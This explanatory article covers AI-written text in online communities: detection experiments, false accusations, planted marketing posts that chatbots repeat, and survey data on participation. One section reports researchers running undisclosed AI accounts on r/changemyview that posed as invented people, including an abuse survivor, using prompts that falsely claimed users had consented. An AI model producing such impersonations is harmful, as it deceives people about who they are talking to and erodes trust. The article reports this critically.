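After the ratings, Joos and colleagues asked the same participants whether they thought a person had written each post without AI.

| Post | Readers thought AI was involved | Readers thought it was entirely human | Couldn't say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-edited (642 judgements) | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Human-written (214 judgements) | 22% | 67% | 10% |

Participants were right 49% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to chance. But that figure depends on the mix of posts, three-quarters of which AI had edited. Participants suspected AI in the edited posts about twice as often as in the originals, so they had some ability to detect it, but far too little to determine whether AI had edited a particular post.

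Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't help hide their editing. Readers recognised 45% of the posts edited with that instruction, compared with 39% of those the models had simply refined. They recognised Claude's edits more often than Gemma's (49% and 37%), but put more trust in the posts Claude had edited.

Jakesch and others (2023) got similar results in six earlier experiments, according to Joos and colleagues. The more than 4,600 participants couldn't reliably tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones in professional, hospitality or dating profiles.

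Practice seems to help. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports that such people are good at detecting AI-generated text. In a smaller test with 30 stories from r/WritingPrompts and AI-written counterparts, a group of one expert and several non-experts caught 69% of the AI-written stories on average. However, the Reddit writers had used abbreviations and capital letters, and the researchers hadn't asked the model to write informally, which someone passing off a chatbot's story as their own could easily do.

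People may also be better at spotting AI-generated media when they work together. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, where members post images and videos and discuss whether they are real. One member may notice an odd shadow that others missed. The paper contrasts this with an online game in which more than 12,500 people judged images on their own and did only slightly better than chance. Text offers fewer visible clues, so discussion might help less with a short comment.

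### Accusations between members

When a community has little AI-written text, most of the posts that readers suspect or detectors flag were written by people. The table applies the error rates from the LinkedIn experiment to 1,000 posts.

| Posts that AI has edited | Edited posts that readers suspect | Human-written posts that readers suspect | Share of suspicions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
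| 50 | 21 | 213 | 91% |
| 100 | 43 | 202 | 82% |
| 300 | 129 | 157 | 55% |
| 500 | 215 | 112 | 34% |

Real accusations are probably more accurate than this, because the researchers asked participants about every post, while forum members usually speak up only when something looks wrong. But even people who are sure can be mistaken. Participants said AI had definitely been involved in 5% of the human-written posts.

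People also suspect each other of using AI when there is little reason to. In the groups without AI tools, participants believed that 14% of the others were using AI. Some may have used an outside chatbot, but the site provided none and the topics, such as cats and dogs, were undemanding. In the chat groups, 94% had used the assistant, but participants suspected only 39% of the others. Members attract suspicion when they copy a chatbot's habits of phrasing, but usually not when they use it to check a fact.

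Some people may face repeated accusations of using AI. Chambers and Kelley found that AI detectors flag autistic people's posts slightly more often, and readers who look for the same signs of formality or repetition could make the same mistake. These arguments can also put off other members. One person told researchers studying knowledge communities in 2025: "When fights break out over who used AI, I just click away."

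Artists have had these disputes for longer. The study of r/RealOrAI cites a 2024 analysis of 140 art subreddits, where members sometimes suspected AI use without supporting evidence. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) uses interviews with participants to describe how a Chinese art-commission community has developed its own way of settling such cases. In an "AI duidu", an accused artist draws on a livestream. The parties place a wager, and the community judges whether the artist could have made the disputed picture.

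Asking an artist to draw live tests whether they can draw, which is easier to judge than whether a particular picture was AI-generated. It also puts the burden of proof on the accused, who may draw badly in front of an audience or not want to appear. Writers would find it harder to clear their names this way, because someone typing an essay live could be copying it from another screen.

### The undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview

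The subreddit r/changemyview, where people post opinions for others to challenge, prohibits undisclosed AI-written comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich broke that rule by using 34 accounts to post AI-written comments under invented identities. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments.

According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each opinion, another model compared them, and an account posted the winner after a random delay. To personalise some replies, a model first guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had agreed to take part, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

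The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that moderators later released, and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. They checked a sample of 100 classifications and found no systematic errors. Readers on an anonymous forum have to take such claims on trust because they can't check them.

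Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that, in the researchers' draft paper, AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judging by deltas. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

Both results are weaker than they look. The system posted the best of 16 attempts, while most people post their first. A delta also shows only that an argument convinced someone at the time, not that the new opinion lasted a week. Some members may have had suspicions but not complained. The moderators had to reassure members that the subreddit's Rule 3 didn't stop them from discussing the fake accounts under the announcement, so members evidently thought that it might.

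Reddit had also removed some of the accounts during the experiment for breaking its terms of service. The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), a copy of the moderators' announcement, lists 13 accounts that were still active, so Reddit had probably removed about 20 of the 34. The announcement doesn't give the exact reasons for the removals, and Reddit's chief lawyer said the company hadn't known about the experiment.

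### The moderators' complaint and the university's response

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university, asking it to advise against publication, review how it had approved the study, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before such experiments. They also objected that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again.

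The committee formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, including consultation with communities before experiments, but said it had no legal power to prevent publication. The university thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. The moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025.

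Reddit's lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced legal demands to the university and the researchers. The researchers decided not to publish and, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, offered a "full and deeply felt apology".

The university also disputed its responsibility. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. The ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules.

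Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that the experiment had harmed the subreddit. In a post quoted by Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asked, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" Because the experiment included an invented abuse survivor, readers may now doubt real survivors who comment there.

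Some readers of Retraction Watch defended the experiment, arguing that members' trust had been misplaced from the start because anyone running an influence campaign could have done the same and wouldn't have told the moderators afterwards. In reply to a similar argument, the moderators said that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the subreddit, without deceiving anyone. A downloaded copy can show how persuasive a reply is, but not whether undisclosed accounts can operate for months in a live community. The researchers could have asked for the moderators' consent to test that. The moderators regularly help researchers who ask first, but they said they would have refused this study.

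The case shows how one community reacted to discovering a deception, but the angry comments don't show whether members left. Researchers could check this by comparing posting on r/changemyview before and after 26 April 2025 with posting on similar debate subreddits over the same months. They would first have to remove the experiment's comments from the earlier period.

### Posts for chatbots to quote

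Covert marketing on Reddit can mislead people who never visit the site. Someone who asks a chatbot about a peptide may get a recommendation that seems to come from ordinary users but started as a planted post, like those moderators found on r/Biohackers.

For example, suppose 20 people post about a supplement and five of them found that it worked. If a company adds ten fake success stories, 15 of the 30 posts are now favourable. A chatbot that summarises them might report that opinion is evenly divided, when only a quarter of the real users benefited. A regular member might notice that the ten new accounts had praised nothing else, or read a reply pointing this out, but the chatbot's user sees only the summary.

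Labels for AI-written text wouldn't stop marketers from posing as ordinary customers, and neither would Reddit's checks that a person is behind an account, because a marketer can write the posts by hand. Chatbots have made these posts quicker to write, but they have mainly increased the reward for planting them, since one post may reach people on several AI services.

The moderators discovered that companies were planting the posts, but not how often chatbots repeated them. Researchers could measure this by asking chatbots the same questions before and after moderators remove a group of planted posts. Even if chatbots repeated only a few, readers could become suspicious of honest recommendations, because a member who was really helped by a treatment now tells the same story as a marketer.

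### What people say and what they do

For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 users of sites such as Stack Overflow, Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. More than half of the survey respondents lived in Asia. The researchers recruited respondents mostly through posts in the communities and a survey-exchange site, so the sample doesn't represent internet users in general.

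Participants trusted AI's accuracy less than the communities', but they increasingly used AI anyway. Several interviewees asked a chatbot first because it replied at once, and went to a community when they needed to be sure. One didn't care about accuracy at all for passing questions. In communities, interviewees valued seeing an answerer's reputation, the votes and the objections in the comments.

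Respondents also reported taking part less than before generative AI. On the survey's scale, the average for commenting fell from 3.37 to 2.48, for asking questions from 3.78 to 3.18, and for answering them from 3.25 to 2.99. These figures rely on people's memory of how active they were several years earlier. People also tend to become less active on a site over time, and the survey had no comparison group. The answers don't show whether distrust caused the fall, and the interviews suggest that convenience mattered at least as much.

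The interviewees reacted to their suspicions in different ways. One couldn't always tell whether an answer came from a person, and refused to use AI at all. Two others reasoned that if they couldn't tell the difference, they might as well ask a chatbot directly. A fourth moved to smaller specialist groups, which "still feel human". About half of the survey respondents said they ignored posts they suspected were AI-written.

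Most respondents thought they could recognise AI-written text, although the interviewees often struggled to. The LinkedIn experiment gives a reason to doubt the confident respondents. If they ignore human-written posts that they mistake for AI, the writers lose readers without being accused, so they have no chance to respond.

Larger counts of behaviour don't match the fall reported in the survey. Ibrahim and Zaki found no drop in requests for practical advice on Reddit. Both results could be right, because the survey covered several sites and newcomers may have replaced members who posted less. But the survey doesn't show what the newcomers did, or how much anyone trusted the replies.

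### Where experiments and real forums agree

In both experiments and real forums, unlabelled AI text can pass without much notice. Participants in the LinkedIn study trusted edited posts as much as the originals, and the accounts on r/changemyview collected deltas for four months. Reddit comments that a detector flagged as AI-generated usually did about as well in votes as others. La Cava and colleagues found that the flagged comments expressed more warmth and gave other people more recognition, much as AI assistants do. Readers may reward these qualities whether or not they recognise the text as AI-generated.

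In the discussion experiment, by contrast, participants with AI tools disliked more comments and thought less of the conversation. They knew that AI was available and had to spend ten minutes with whatever their group wrote. Neither is usually true of Reddit's readers, who can scroll past a dull comment without voting on it. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to a site that gives all its members an AI writing tool than to a forum where a few people quietly use their own.

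Evidence about emotional support also conflicts. People in an experiment found a message less helpful when they knew it came from AI, yet patients on the Chinese counselling site moved their posts to the forum where a chatbot replied. The patients were choosing between a quick reply and a wait for one of the site's counsellors, who seldom replied, so they may have moved even if they valued human replies more.

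Ratings from a single session can't show whether people will keep using a site. A forum that already requires disclosure could test this by showing the labels to a random half of its readers and hiding them from the rest for several months. If the readers who saw labels gave posts with disclosures fewer votes but visited just as often, disclosure would have reduced approval for the writers without driving readers away.
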